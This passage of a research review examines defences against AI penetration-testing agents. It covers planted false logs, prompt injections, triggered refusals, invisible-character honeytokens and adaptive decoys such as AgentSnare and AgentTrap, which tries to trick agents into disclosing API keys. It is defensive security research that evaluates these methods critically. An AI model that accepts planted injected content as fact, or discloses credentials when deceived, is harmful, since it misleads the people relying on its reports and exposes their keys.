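| Best 3 techniques × best 3 data points | 98.8% | 92.4% | 95.2% | 82.8% |
| Best 5 × best 5 | 87.5% | 86.9% | 85.1% | 75.8% |
| Best 10 × best 10 | 86.4% | 80.1% | 79.6% | 71.4% |
| All | 55.3% | 68.0% | 63.7% | 62.3% |

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues ranked the techniques and data points by their worst result across the four models, which is sensible for a defender who does not know which model the attacker will use. But they used the same four models to rank the combinations and to score them. A combination at the top of a ranking usually owes its place partly to luck, so its score tends to fall when someone tests it again.

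Something like this may have happened here. In the paper's separate test of injection wording on GPT-4o, the five best techniques in the five best data points succeeded 63.3% of the time without the wording, well below the 87.5% in the table. Different payloads may explain part of the gap.

GPT-4o's jump from 55.3% to 86.4% is also puzzling. The 100 combinations in the ten-by-ten set are about half of those tested. If every combination counted equally, the other half would have averaged only about 20–25%. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that the kind of data point made little difference, unless the two rows come from tests with different payloads.

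Among the three agents, the harness mattered less than the model. The five-by-five set succeeded 79% of the time against AutoAttacker, 83% against PentestGPT and 84% against PenHeal. All three summarise what they read. In their 2024 preprint, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tested HackingBuddyGPT, which outputs only the next command and keeps no summary. When the researchers assumed the worst-case model, their defences did poorly overall against this agent because a payload had fewer chances to influence it. They did not consider this a major problem, since they expected future agents to write down their reasoning. ARTEX fits that expectation because it keeps a lasting database of findings.

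### What counts as a success

Giving every item once to every pairing of agent and model produces about 51,000 responses, too many to read by hand, so Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had a judge model score them. A misinformation payload succeeded if the planted claim appeared in the agent's written notes. Techniques that exploit the model directly, such as triggered refusals, succeeded if the agent behaved as the defender intended.

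The defence success rate can rise even when the defender has prevented no break-in. The log entry falsely reporting that all known CVEs are fixed counts as a successful payload if the summariser copies it into the notes, but the planner could still try one of the CVEs a few minutes later and get in. The agent might also give up on a server that it would have failed to breach anyway. A lenient judge could even count an accurate summary, such as "A log entry claims that the system is up to date", as a success for the defender.

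The scoring rule is not entirely clear either. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also write that a payload of this type succeeds if it makes the agent conclude that there are no vulnerabilities and therefore stop. That is a much harder test than getting into the notes, and the published averages do not separate the two.

In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked false evidence through to the agent's final report. They put a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the agent and a deliberately vulnerable web shop. The proxy altered certain responses by a fixed rule that did not depend on which model was attacking. Five models carried out three tasks, with 15 pairs of runs per model per task, or 450 runs in total. Only one run in each pair had the altered responses.

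In one task, the proxy replaced the results of recognisable SQL injection attempts with failures. The agents took a median of 14 more actions than in the matching runs and repeated themselves more, but no model recovered a properly supported finding. In another task, the proxy removed the evidence from one login token, but the agent could recover it by logging in again. The agents obtained the evidence in 45 of 75 runs and reported it with proper support in 44 of those. The outcome therefore depended heavily on whether the agent could find the truth elsewhere, and whether it had read a false response was a poor guide to the result.

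Chen and colleagues also checked their judges. Two judge models independently scored all 450 reports without being told which model had written them or whether the responses had been altered. They agreed on 416, a third judge settled the other 34, and a human expert audited every final label. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' preprint describes no comparable check. Its judge was GPT-4o, which was also one of the models under test, so the judge and the agent could have missed the same things.

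### From one trap to several

A success rate of 55% may sound modest, but an agent exploring a network can meet many traps. Let *p* be the chance that a trap works when the agent reads it. The trap fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the outcomes are independent, *k* traps all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 5, this is 1 − 1/32, or about 97%.

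Ayzenshteyn and colleagues compare the effect to crossing a minefield. For Llama, the model that best resisted their top combinations, they calculate a chance of more than 95% that at least one of five randomly chosen traps works. They appear to have used the formula above, since it gives exactly their result for forewarned attackers, where a rate of 14.19% per trap becomes 78.35% after ten traps.

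Independence is a doubtful assumption, because the same model reads every trap in an attack, with the same harness and instructions. Suppose half of all attackers are careless and fall for any given trap 90% of the time, while the other half are careful and fall for it only 10% of the time, so the average *p* is still 0.5. After five traps, nearly all the careless attackers have fallen for at least one, but only 41% of the careful ones have. The overall share is about 70%, whereas the formula gives 97%. If the careful half were completely immune, the share could not exceed 50% however many traps the defender planted. Whenever attackers differ in how likely they are to fall for a trap, putting the average *p* into the formula gives too high an answer for two or more traps.

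For the same average success rate, independent traps are more likely to produce at least one success if their individual rates differ. Two traps with rates of 90% and 10% have a 91% chance that at least one works, compared with 75% for two traps at 50%. A defender who doesn't know the attacker therefore has good reason to mix techniques, especially if the models that resist one technique are vulnerable to another.

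One trap can also change how the agent responds to the next. An agent that recognises a trap may distrust everything else on the machine, as some agents did in the *Say Shibboleth* experiment after they spotted the injection. An agent that accepts a false lead may follow it away from the remaining traps, or may more readily accept a second false lead that fits the first.

The formula also counts only the traps that the agent reads. Ghifiardi's agent took the genuine key without opening a decoy, so *k* was zero and so was the chance of deceiving it. A trap that works may still not stop the attack. If each trap works half the time but only one in ten of those successes ends the attack, each trap has a 5% chance of stopping the agent. Five such traps would stop it about 23% of the time, even if they were independent.

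### Full attacks on 11 machines

In the full attacks, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues measured whether the agent got in. They used 11 capture-the-flag machines built by Team bi0s (five easy, four medium and two hard) and ran PentestGPT with GPT-4o on each machine three times without defences and three times with them. The agent had to find and exploit a way in, then find and exploit a way to gain root access.

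To defend a machine, the researchers drew ten traps at random from the ten-by-ten set and placed them strategically. Ten traps is a high density for a single small machine. In an ordinary company network with the same number of traps, an agent could look in many more places without encountering one.

A defender can plant such items with CHeaT, the open-source command-line tool that accompanies the work. The user names a file and either chooses a technique or lets the tool pick one at random, and the tool inserts a payload into the file. It keeps a list of what it has planted and can remove one item or all of them. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues released the tool in June 2025 with the payloads, the machines and written solutions for each. This lets other researchers repeat the tests, but the standard payloads and the solutions may also end up in the training data of later models.

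The agent failed in all 33 defended runs. Without the defences, it had these results:

| Machine | Initial break-in | Root access |
|---|---:|---:|
| UbuntuX | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| VulBox | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Shocker | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Corpnet | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DGPro | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| CornHub | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Imagery | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Tr4c3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Hackme | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
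| Kermit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GitGambit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 14 of 33 | 18 of 33 |

The agent never broke into four of the machines even without defences, so the 12 defended runs on those machines could not show any benefit at that stage. On the other seven, it broke in in 14 of 21 runs without the traps and in none with them.

The agent also gained root access more often than it broke in. On CornHub it never broke in but gained root access three times. This is possible only if the researchers scored the stages separately, presumably by giving the agent a foothold after it failed to get one. The table therefore does not show how many runs were complete takeovers, but at most 11 undefended runs can have included both a break-in and root access.

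With the defences in place, the agent never found the way in, which it had found in 19 of the 33 undefended runs. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues attribute this to false CVEs, credentials and web directories that filled the agent's notes. They do not explain whether the defended agent was also given a foothold so that it could attempt the later stages. If it was not, the zeros for root access on the defended machines only reflect its failure to get in.

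An extra test with HackingBuddyGPT partly fills this gap, because that agent starts with an ordinary user's account. It gained root access in 9 of 33 undefended runs and in none of 33 defended ones. All nine successes came from three easy machines, where the standard command that the model always tried happened to help.

PentestGPT also had human help. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*, explain how to repeat the test. A person follows the agent's instructions on the original machine, plants the defences and then repeats the attack, which takes more than an hour per trial. Two certified penetration testers supervised the original runs. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues give no fixed limit on steps or time, so someone had to decide when a misled agent had failed, probably knowing that the machine was defended. If the original runs followed the same order,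 the operator's experience from the undefended run would have helped the attacker, if anything.

The most serious limitation is the choice of attacker. The main test used one agent and one model, GPT-4o, on which the researchers had developed their payloads. In the single-item test, they checked whether the payloads carried over to other models, but they did not check this in the full attacks.

*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compared an old version of PentestGPT that relied on a human operator with an autonomous one running on Claude. The autonomous version completed attacks that the old one could not. But the old version still worked through about half of the subtasks on machines it never solved, which suggests that counting only break-ins misses some of an agent's progress.

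Results can vary much more across a broader set of attackers. *AgentTrap* covers eight agents with two models each. Its counterattack, which tries to obtain the agent's key to its model service, worked against only two of the eight. One agent ran its tools in an isolated environment with no access to the key, so the model could not have disclosed it even if completely deceived.

### How much 33 failures can show

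An agent can fail 33 times in a row and still have some chance of success. If its true chance of breaking in is *q* and the runs are independent, it fails every time with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>33</sup>. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 8.7%, so the results are compatible with any success rate from 0 to roughly 9%. The more common two-sided 95% interval extends to 10.6%.

With 33 failures and no successes, the usual textbook formula would give an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that success was impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such formulas for small evaluations of language models, because they assume many independent samples, and recommends exact or Bayesian methods instead. The range of 0 to 8.7% comes from an exact method, but it still assumes that the samples are independent.

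The upper limit rises to about 13% for the 21 defended runs where the agent had a demonstrated chance of getting in. However, three runs on the same machine are unlikely to be fully independent. In the extreme case where all three always have the same result, there are only seven observations and the limit is about 35%.

The traps almost certainly worked against this agent, although the size of the remaining risk is uncertain. If they had made no difference, each of the seven machines would have been as likely to do worse with them as better, and the probability of all seven doing better would have been 1 in 128.

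### The 90% and the 100%

The success rates of "up to 90%" in the 2024 preprint and 100% in the 2025 paper measure different things, so the higher figure does not show an improvement. The preprint's abstract refers to tests on capture-the-flag machines, but its results cover only single responses to altered items.

The 90% probably refers to the best combination of technique and data point, which succeeded 90.5% of the time on GPT-4o, 95.2% on Claude and Gemini, and 100% on Llama. These percentages match 19, 20 and 21 successes out of 21. Three summarising agents and seven injection wordings would give 21 trials, so each figure may be based on 21 responses. If so, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o would be about 70% to 99%. The preprint's average success rates over all combinations ranged from 55% on Llama to 77% on Claude, but they are not directly comparable with the later averages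 because the payloads and data points had changed.

The 100% figure is the share of attacks that failed. The abstract of the 2025 paper describes it as protecting 11 machines, and the instructions for repeating the test call it a defence success rate, a term also used elsewhere for a false claim entering the agent's notes. Without traps, the agent already failed to break in 58% of the time, and it never broke into four of the machines. The traps reduced the number of break-ins from 14 to none, in a test of one 2024 model in an agent that needed a person to type its commands.

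## Fixed traps against newer agents, and decoys that respond to the attacker

When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted fixed traps on 11 machines, an agent running on GPT-4o failed every attack. They argued that the weaknesses these traps exploit come from how developers design and train language models, and so will probably persist in future models.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues trace each weakness to a cause of this kind. Training bias comes from next-token prediction. A model has no internal way to verify what it reads, so it adopts false statements. It attends unevenly to long text and favours the most recent part, so a larger context window or a separate memory does not remove the limit on memory. Safeguards respond to predictable cues, so a defender can trigger them in any model that has them.

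Even if all of this is right, a particular trap may stop working. A model can trust most of what it reads and still ignore a false log entry because it has a better lead. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues partly allow for this by comparing their approach to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. They expect defenders to extend the approach as models develop new failings. Website owners have had to replace their CAPTCHAs repeatedly as programs learned to solve them, so the comparison suggests the approach could last even if individual traps stop working.

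### Thirteen fixed traps in 2026

Wang and colleagues tested how well the traps still worked. They recreated 13 of the 15 techniques from 2025, leaving out loops and the strings of rare tokens that disrupt some models. They drew 15 targets at random from CVE-Bench, a collection of 40 critical vulnerabilities in real web applications. An evaluator program in each target checks whether the attacker has caused a specified kind of damage, such as reading a secret file or logging in as the administrator. The attacker was a recent, autonomous release of PentestGPT, which could make up to 200 tool calls per run.

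In the current version of the study, four models attacked the 15 applications, making 60 pairs of attacker and vulnerability. The agents succeeded in 29 pairs with the traps in place and 29 without them. An earlier version with three models also found no difference, with 18 successes out of 45 pairs in each condition. In that version, agents had one attempt at each pair without traps and three with them, and a pair counted as a success if any attempt succeeded. The traps could therefore have made a single attempt somewhat less likely to succeed without changing the total.

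The agents' behaviour makes a large effect unlikely, though. Eight of the 13 traps led to no action. The other five each diverted the agent for one or two actions before it returned to the real target. Wang and colleagues found three reasons for this.

Six traps did not match the agent's hypothesis about how to break in. The agent had seen signs of a flaw in the web application, so it ignored a statement that the host had no vulnerabilities, a lure that advertised the Heartbleed bug, a supposedly private exploit script, a prompt injection, and a suggestion to download and run a program. The Heartbleed result fits poorly with the persistence claim, since a model with a training bias should pursue a famous bug. The agent may still have had the bias but given more weight to a flaw it had already verified.

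Another five traps were relevant enough for the agent to investigate, but it could disprove or dismiss them with little effort. It stopped following a trail of administrator logins after two failed connections. It spent two actions on a script that supposedly switched off monitoring, then decided that the script was an untrustworthy lure. It responded to a notice prohibiting penetration testing with a single check, then continued the attack.

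The last two traps used special characters that make a model read text differently from how a person would. One hid the web server's version number, and the other altered a password. The agent recovered the useful content and continued the attack because it had stronger evidence from the real target than from the traps.

The trial is stronger evidence against the traps than against the idea that models have lasting weaknesses. Wang and colleagues adapted the traps to comments in web pages and other text that an agent's tools would return from a web application. Each application had a critical flaw, so an agent that had found it had little reason to explore. An intruder who has run out of leads in a large network might be more willing to follow a planted one. The notice about penetration testing was also much milder than the text Tracebit used to stop its agents, so the trial provides little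 evidence about refusals triggered by other subjects.

### How AgentSnare answers an intruder

Wang and colleagues built AgentSnare, an adaptive decoy that creates its content during the attack in response to what the agent does. They designed its answers to fit the lead the agent is following, hold up when checked and point to further evidence. Like the fixed traps, AgentSnare relies on the agent's trust in input, but it provides much more material for the agent to trust.

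The decoy first has to attract the agent. A proxy in front of the real application adds hints to the application's responses, in places such as page comments, response headers and robots.txt. The hints lead to a supposed maintenance login that requires no password and runs on another machine. AgentSnare generates the hints for each application from its public pages and templates, without using any description of the real vulnerability. The proxy does not change how the application handles requests, so the real vulnerability remains exploitable.

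Behind the login, a fixed program called ShadowOS simulates a computer. It keeps a record, W, of established facts about the decoy's files, accounts and passwords, and of any changes the agent has made. It also keeps a graph of what the agent could investigate next, which links related items, such as a password and the database it opens. For each command, ShadowOS finds the parts of the graph connected to that command, which set a limit, F, on what the next reply may reveal.

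A small language model writes the reply. It is a version of Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, which Wang and colleagues trained further for this job. At step *t*, the model M produces

(*õ*<sub>t</sub>, ΔW<sub>t</sub>) = M(*h*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>, W<sub>t</sub>, F<sub>t</sub>, *q*)

Here *h*<sub>t</sub> is the history of the attack, *a*<sub>t</sub> is the agent's latest command and *q* is a profile of the server and application. The output *õ*<sub>t</sub> is a proposed reply, and ΔW<sub>t</sub> lists the new facts that would have to be true for the reply to make sense.

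The model cannot change the record directly. ShadowOS first checks that the reply fits the command and has the right format. The new facts must agree with the record, lie within the limit and be reproducible later. The reply must also contain no real secrets and obey the basic rules of files, users, processes and permissions. If the reply passes, ShadowOS adds the facts to the record and sends the reply to the agent. Otherwise, it leaves the record unchanged and sends an error message that reveals nothing new.

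Suppose the agent has logged in to the decoy and asks for the contents of .env, a file where web applications often keep settings and passwords. The limit allows settings and credentials in the reply, but not an unrelated way to gain administrator rights. The model proposes a file containing the address of an internal database and the details of a deployment account. In ΔW it lists the file's contents, the database host, the account and the link between them. ShadowOS finds no conflict with the record, adds these facts to it and shows the agent the file. If an earlier reply had given a different address for the same database, ShadowOS would have rejected the proposal.

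The agent might next try the account on the database. With a fixed fake password, the login would fail and the agent would probably drop the lead. ShadowOS can let the login succeed, because the record already links the account to the database, giving the agent more of the decoy to explore. If the agent reads .env again an hour later, it finds the same password and any changes it has made to the file. A language model that answered each command independently could easily invent a different password the second time.

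### Training on simulated attacks

Wang and colleagues trained the small model on simulated attacks in which one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the attacker and another played the decoy, each with its own instructions and history. The scenarios covered 12 kinds of attacker goal, such as finding credentials, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines.

In each round, the attacker model issued a command and the decoy model wrote three alternative replies. Checks removed any that broke ShadowOS's rules. For each remaining reply, the attacker model predicted four possible next actions, as though it had received only that reply. The system chose the reply whose predicted actions most often kept the attacker in the decoy. It broke ties first by choosing the reply that prompted more investigation of the newly revealed items, then by choosing the one that less often made the attacker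 suspicious, ended the attack or sent the attacker back to the real target. The system then added the chosen reply to the history and began the next round.

The final training set contained 24,807 chosen replies from 503 simulated attacks. With three candidates for each reply and four predicted reactions to each candidate, choosing them could have required nearly 300,000 predictions. Qwen3-4B learned to produce the chosen replies directly, so it doesn't have to compare candidates during a real attack.

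The training data contained nothing from CVE-Bench, and the simulated attacker was a DeepSeek model, while the detailed results cover models from Anthropic, OpenAI and MiniMax. Good results against these models are therefore reasonable evidence that a black-box defender could use the method. The defender needs a profile of their own server and application, but they already have that information.

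### Delay, Divert and Defuse

Counting break-ins does not reveal how a decoy affected the attack before it ended, so Wang and colleagues added three measures. Let *T* be the number of tool calls in a run and *D* the number directed at the decoy. The agent's first valid action in the decoy is call number *τ*, and *D*′ is the number of decoy calls after that. Then

Delay = *D* / *T*

Divert = *D*′ / (*T* − *τ*)

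Delay is the decoy's share of the whole attack, and Divert is its share once the agent has entered. The remaining measure concerns the agent's attempts to report that it has completed its task. If the agent makes *C* valid attempts and *C*<sub>D</sub> of them rest on evidence from the decoy, then

Defuse = *C*<sub>D</sub> / *C*

For example, suppose an agent makes 100 calls and enters the decoy on call 20. Of the remaining 80 calls, 44 go to the decoy, 30 to the real application and 6 to neither. Delay includes the entry call, so it is 45/100, or 45%. Divert is 44/80, or 55%. If the agent reports success four times and uses evidence from the decoy in three of those reports, Defuse is 75%. The other report could describe a real break-in, so the evaluator's verdict on the real application is essential.

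Delay measures the share of calls made to the decoy, not the time lost. A decoy call could take a second while a call to the real target takes ten minutes. With a limit of 200 calls, each decoy call leaves one fewer for the real attack. An attacker with no such limit could continue afterwards and lose only time.

### Results by attacker model

Wang and colleagues compared AgentSnare with two other honeypots. Cowrie, a widely used open-source honeypot, imitates a computer using a prebuilt file system and scripted replies to commands. HoneyLLMd tracks the stage of the attack with a probabilistic model and uses GPT-5.4-mini to write replies that fit that stage. All three decoys used the same entry hints, so the differences in their results come from what happened after the agent followed the hints.

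The version with three attacker models gave these results, with three runs for every combination of model, application and decoy:

| Attacker model | Decoy | Delay | Divert | Defuse | Real applications exploited |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cowrie | 13.8% | 23.8% | 13.2% | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | HoneyLLMd | 34.1% | 46.8% | 81.4% | 7 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AgentSnare | 47.0% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 0 of 15 |
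| GPT-5.4 | Cowrie | 19.9% | 22.1% | 49.4% | 1 of 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | HoneyLLMd | 20.1% | 21.9% | 72.0% | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | AgentSnare | 37.7% | 45.0% | 96.5% | 0 of 15 |
| MiniMax M3 | Cowrie | 19.1% | 24.5% | 24.8% | 2 of 15 |
| MiniMax M3 | HoneyLLMd | 34.3% | 41.9% | 54.8% | 3 of 15 |
| MiniMax M3 | AgentSnare | 55.7% | 64.7% | 81.8% | 0 of 15 |
| All three | Cowrie | 17.6% | 23.5% | 29.7% | 12 of 45 |
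| All three | HoneyLLMd | 29.5% | 36.9% | 72.2% | 10 of 45 |
| All three | AgentSnare | 46.8% | 55.9% | 90.0% | 0 of 45 |

Without any defence, Claude exploited 13 of the 15 applications, GPT-5.4 exploited 3 and MiniMax exploited 2. The agents had one attempt per application in those tests, but three when they faced decoys. This explains how MiniMax could do slightly better against HoneyLLMd than with no decoy. It also makes AgentSnare's result more impressive, because the agents had three times as many attempts and none succeeded.

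Most of the evidence that AgentSnare prevents break-ins comes from Claude, because the other two models rarely succeeded even without it. With no defense in place, agents running on the three models exploited 18 pairs in total, and AgentSnare protected all 18. That is a small sample, so an agent with a 15% chance of exploiting each pair within three attempts would still fail on all 18 about one time in 20.

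The drop from 13 to zero is nevertheless much too large to be luck, and lost calls alone probably do not explain it. If Claude used all 200 calls in a run, a Delay of 47% would still leave it about 106 for other things. Of Claude's 263 valid attempts to report success, 242 relied on evidence from the decoy. An agent that believes it has found what it was looking for in the decoy has less reason to keep attacking the real application, and this may matter more than the number of calls the decoy uses up.

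Cowrie's results show that a decoy can help without adapting its content. Its file system and replies were ready before the attack, yet the number of exploited pairs fell to 12, compared with 18 for the 13 fixed traps. An agent can spend much longer exploring a simulated computer than reading a comment in a web page. With Cowrie, agents still spent more of their calls on the real target than on the decoy through most of the attack. With HoneyLLMd, they divided their calls more evenly. With AgentSnare, agents kept moving between the target and the decoy, but spent more calls on the decoy in the later stages.

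### What the training and the fixed program add

To find out which parts of AgentSnare mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them and repeated the test with GPT-5.4 as the attacker:

| Version of the decoy | Delay | Divert | Defuse | Real applications exploited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete AgentSnare | 37.7% | 45.0% | 96.5% | 0 of 15 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B with ShadowOS | 34.4% | 38.0% | 85.5% | 3 of 15 |
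| Trained model without ShadowOS | 34.6% | 38.5% | 82.2% | 1 of 15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with instructions only | 37.0% | 43.7% | 88.6% | 3 of 15 |

Removing ShadowOS lowered Defuse the most, by more than 14 percentage points. This is probably because an agent tends to check its evidence before reporting success, and reading the same thing through different commands is likely to reveal contradictions. The additional training also improved all three measures. But without either component, GPT-5.4-mini came within two points of the full system on Delay and Divert, so most of the ability to keep an agent occupied seems to come from a capable model writing plausible replies.

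Wang and colleagues conclude that reliable protection requires both the training and ShadowOS, since only the complete system had no break-ins. The numbers are too small to support this firmly, because GPT-5.4 exploited only three applications with no defence, and a difference of three out of 15 could easily be chance. The three measures also predicted break-ins poorly in this test. HoneyLLMd had a Delay of only 20.1% against GPT-5.4 and allowed no break-ins, while GPT-5.4-mini with instructions had a Delay of 37.0% and allowed three. Repeating the test with Claude as the attacker would be far more informative, because Claude exploited almost everything when there was no defence.

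### Running costs

AgentSnare calls its small model once for each command that reaches the decoy. At the average Delay, a run that used all 200 calls would need about 94 replies. Wang and colleagues trained the model in a format that uses two bytes per parameter, so its four billion parameters take up roughly 8 gigabytes. A defender can therefore run it on a single graphics card instead of paying a provider for each reply. Comparing alternative replies takes far more computing, but happens only once, before the decoy goes into service.

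A defender who uses a larger model during the attack may pay more. Roh and colleagues tested a component that called a language model up to three times per run to add new deceptive material. The median cost was $1.80 to $1.90 per attacked run. A company can afford that for a single attack, but the cost could add up on a public website that attackers probe constantly. AgentSnare limits this cost by responding only to commands that reach the decoy.

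### The real target is still there

AgentSnare does not block the real application, so an agent in the decoy can go back to it at any time. Roh and colleagues point out that the application is safe only while the agent prefers the decoy. On average, more than half of the agents' calls went somewhere other than the decoy, and many of those went to an application with a critical flaw that was still exploitable.

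An adaptive decoy also cannot influence an agent that never enters it. Ghifiardi's small agent had used a genuine leaked key and skipped the fixed decoys, and it did the same in a single run with an adaptive decoy that could produce endless pages of false leads. The agents in Wang and colleagues' study usually found the decoy's entrance, but hints pointing to it appeared in every response from the application. A defender might not want to advertise a decoy that widely, because a search engine's crawler or a company's own agent would receive the same hints.

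### AgentTrap and the attacker's keys

*AgentTrap* (October 2026) reports a much smaller effect from a similar idea. AgentTrap protects a web application by adding sentinel endpoints, extra addresses that ordinary users have no reason to visit. When an agent sends a request to one, AgentTrap returns false responses modelled on the real application and keeps track of what it has told the agent. It then escalates according to the agent's behaviour, giving the agent reasons to continue and trying to get the agent to disclose information about itself, including the API key its harness uses to pay for the language model.

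The test used eight attack agents with two models each, and every combination attacked the application three times under each condition, giving 48 runs per condition. The attackers exploited the real target in 46 runs (95.8%) with no defence and in 38 (79.2%) with AgentTrap, so AgentTrap prevented about one in six of the expected break-ins. If the runs were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Runs with the same agent and model probably resemble each other, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

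AgentTrap did better than two simpler versions of the decoy, one that used static deception and one that escalated in a fixed way without adjusting to the agent. This suggests that responding to the attacker helps, but nearly four out of five attacks still succeeded against the best version.

Eight agents each made six runs with AgentTrap active, and it captured an API key in 9 of those 48 runs (18.8%). All the captures came from two agents, which disclosed a key in 9 of their 12 combined runs.

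Agents sometimes resisted because the model recognised that a request was deceptive and refused it. In other cases the harness isolated the key from the agent's tools, so deceiving the model was not enough. Isolation is more dependable, because recognition depends on the model's judgement each time and a more convincing request might succeed where an earlier one failed. An attacker can also add isolation without changing models.

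The low capture rate is compatible with the earlier study of 12 attack tools, in which researchers could steal at least the model service's key from 11. Those researchers ran their own code and exploited weaknesses in the surrounding software, so they could reach keys that the agent's own tools could not.

### Why AgentSnare and AgentTrap had such different results

AgentSnare reduced the number of exploited pairs from 18 to zero, while AgentTrap reduced the number of successful runs from 46 to 38. A pair counted as protected only if all three attempts on it failed, whereas each failed run counted separately in AgentTrap's favor. The count was stricter for AgentSnare, so the difference in counting does not explain the gap.

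The difficulty of the targets may explain part of it. Agents exploited AgentTrap's application almost every time when it had no defence, so it was probably an easy target. A capable agent may need only a few requests to break into such an application, which leaves a decoy little time to attract it. The agent could also visit the decoy, abandon it and still have plenty of its budget left for the real flaw. CVE-Bench was harder for most of the models in AgentSnare's test, and a struggling agent has more reason to follow a promising hint. But Claude exploited 13 of the 15 applications without a defence and none with AgentSnare, so difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

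The decoys also offer the agent different things. AgentTrap's sentinel endpoints belong to the same web application as the real target, so they compete with it for the agent's attention. AgentSnare presents what looks like a way into a whole computer, with files, accounts and connections to other machines. An agent looking for a way in may see free access to a server as more valuable than another web address. The decoy can then supply evidence that the agent mistakes for success. AgentTrap is also meant to collect evidence about the attacker, and the best way to do that may not be the best way to keep the attacker from the real target.

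The range of attackers is another likely cause. AgentSnare was tested against several models, but all of them ran in one harness, PentestGPT, with the same limit on tool calls. AgentTrap was tested against eight different agents, and its results on key capture show how much the harness can matter. For example, an agent that assigns separate workers to separate leads could send one worker into AgentSnare's decoy while another continued to attack the real application. However, AgentTrap's test used only one web application, compared with 15 in AgentSnare's, and some peculiarity of that application could have made the decoy less attractive.

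A decoy may not have to be adaptive to work well. The 13 fixed traps that failed used the same techniques in every application. Roh and colleagues instead planned fixed lures for each application after reading its source code, and moved confirmed attackers to a clone. This prevented nearly all break-ins, and adding new material during the attack brought no significant further improvement.

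## Detecting that an attacker is a language model, and which one

A defender can detect an attacker without knowing what it is. For example, a login to a decoy account reveals an intruder, whether it came from a person, a script or an attack agent. Knowing that a language model is running the attack, and which model and harness are involved, can then help the defender choose a response.

A language model detected on a network may be an employee's coding assistant rather than an intruder. In July 2026, the security company Sophos reported that ordinary coding assistants were setting off rules written to catch attackers. One rule, more than five years old, looked for a way of formatting text that attackers used to disguise commands in PowerShell, a Windows command language. AI agents now write similar commands during normal work. When a command fails, they also try one tool after another until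 something works, much as a human intruder does. A company whose staff use such assistants therefore still needs evidence that an agent is somewhere it has no reason to be, such as a triggered honeytoken.

### Lures that a skilled person would avoid

A decoy can sometimes reveal both that there is an intruder and that it is probably an agent. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted a message, supposedly from the IT department, with a link to an important server. The wording of the link's address made it obvious that it was a trap. Agents often followed such links anyway, but the researchers expected that a skilled human tester would not.

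They did not test this lure on people, so it is unclear how strongly a visit points to an agent. The nearest comparison is the questionnaire study by Prinos and colleagues, in which models chose 78.5% of the traps and human testers chose 37%. If half of all intruders were agents, the chance that an intruder who took one such trap was an agent would be

0.785 / (0.785 + 0.37) ≈ 68%

That is better than chance but far from proof. The questionnaire's decoys were meant to look genuine. An obvious lure might separate agents from skilled people better, though a careless employee could still click on it.

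The bait script appears to switch off the security software but raises an alarm when someone runs it. That alarm is good evidence of an intruder, but weaker evidence of whether the intruder is a language model or a human, because human intruders also want that software off.

Newer agents are warier of both, and those in the 2026 trial by Wang and colleagues ignored or soon dropped similar bait. Defenders can still make use of a brief look at a bait script by setting the alarm to go off when anyone opens the file, instead of waiting for someone to run it.

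### Characters that people and models read differently

A computer stores text as a series of numbered characters, some of which have no visible shape and may not appear on a screen. A language model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, works from the stored characters, including the invisible ones. The model then interprets the tokens according to what it learned in training.

Some characters leave text looking normal to people but change what a language model reads, while others change how the text looks on screen but hardly affect the model. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues call both kinds asymmetric characters and use them to make honeytokens that show who read them.

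A defender can add an ending to a web address in invisible characters that a language model reads as ordinary letters. The model includes the ending in plain letters when it requests the address, while a person typing the address leaves it out, so a request for the longer address suggests that a model read the text. A simple script that copies links should send the invisible characters unchanged, so the defender may be able to distinguish it from a model too.

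The researchers tested the idea on a password from a practice exercise in which the player logs in to a server with known credentials. They inserted one of 11 special characters into the password between 1 and 20 times, at random positions. A person viewed and copied the password in the text editor nano, and four models from 2024 reproduced it from the same text. The researchers counted a model as detected if its password differed from the person's. Some characters worked much better than others, and a few worked consistently on all four models.

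The result depends on how the person or agent copies the password. A person using a different editor might produce a different version than the one in the test. An agent might also send the file's contents straight to a login program, so the password would arrive exactly as stored because the model never retyped it. The test compared models with only one manual copying method, so it doesn't show how often the honeytoken would misclassify a person or a script as a model.

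The same mismatch can hide information. A character that a terminal ignores may make a model overlook a version number that administrators can still read. An invisible character in a file name can stop an agent from opening the file, because models often reproduce the name incorrectly. A person can still open it by letting the terminal complete the name.

Other strings disrupt the model's output. Some tokens appear so rarely in training that a model barely learns to process them, and a few in a row can make it produce nonsense. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that the open models Llama, Mistral and Falcon were particularly susceptible. Unlike hiding text, this technique aims to stop the model from working properly rather than to mislead it about the target.

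The newer agents that Wang and colleagues tested recovered hidden and altered text by normalising it, or converting it to its ordinary form. If an agent logged in with the normalised honeytoken password, the defender would mistake it for a person. The login would still raise an alarm, because nobody should be using that password.

Attackers cannot safely delete every unusual character. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues point out that some belong to normal text in other languages, such as Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. But a harness can safely remove many control characters, and *Say Shibboleth* lists this clean-up among the ways harnesses differ. A trick that no longer works on the model might therefore still help to identify the harness.

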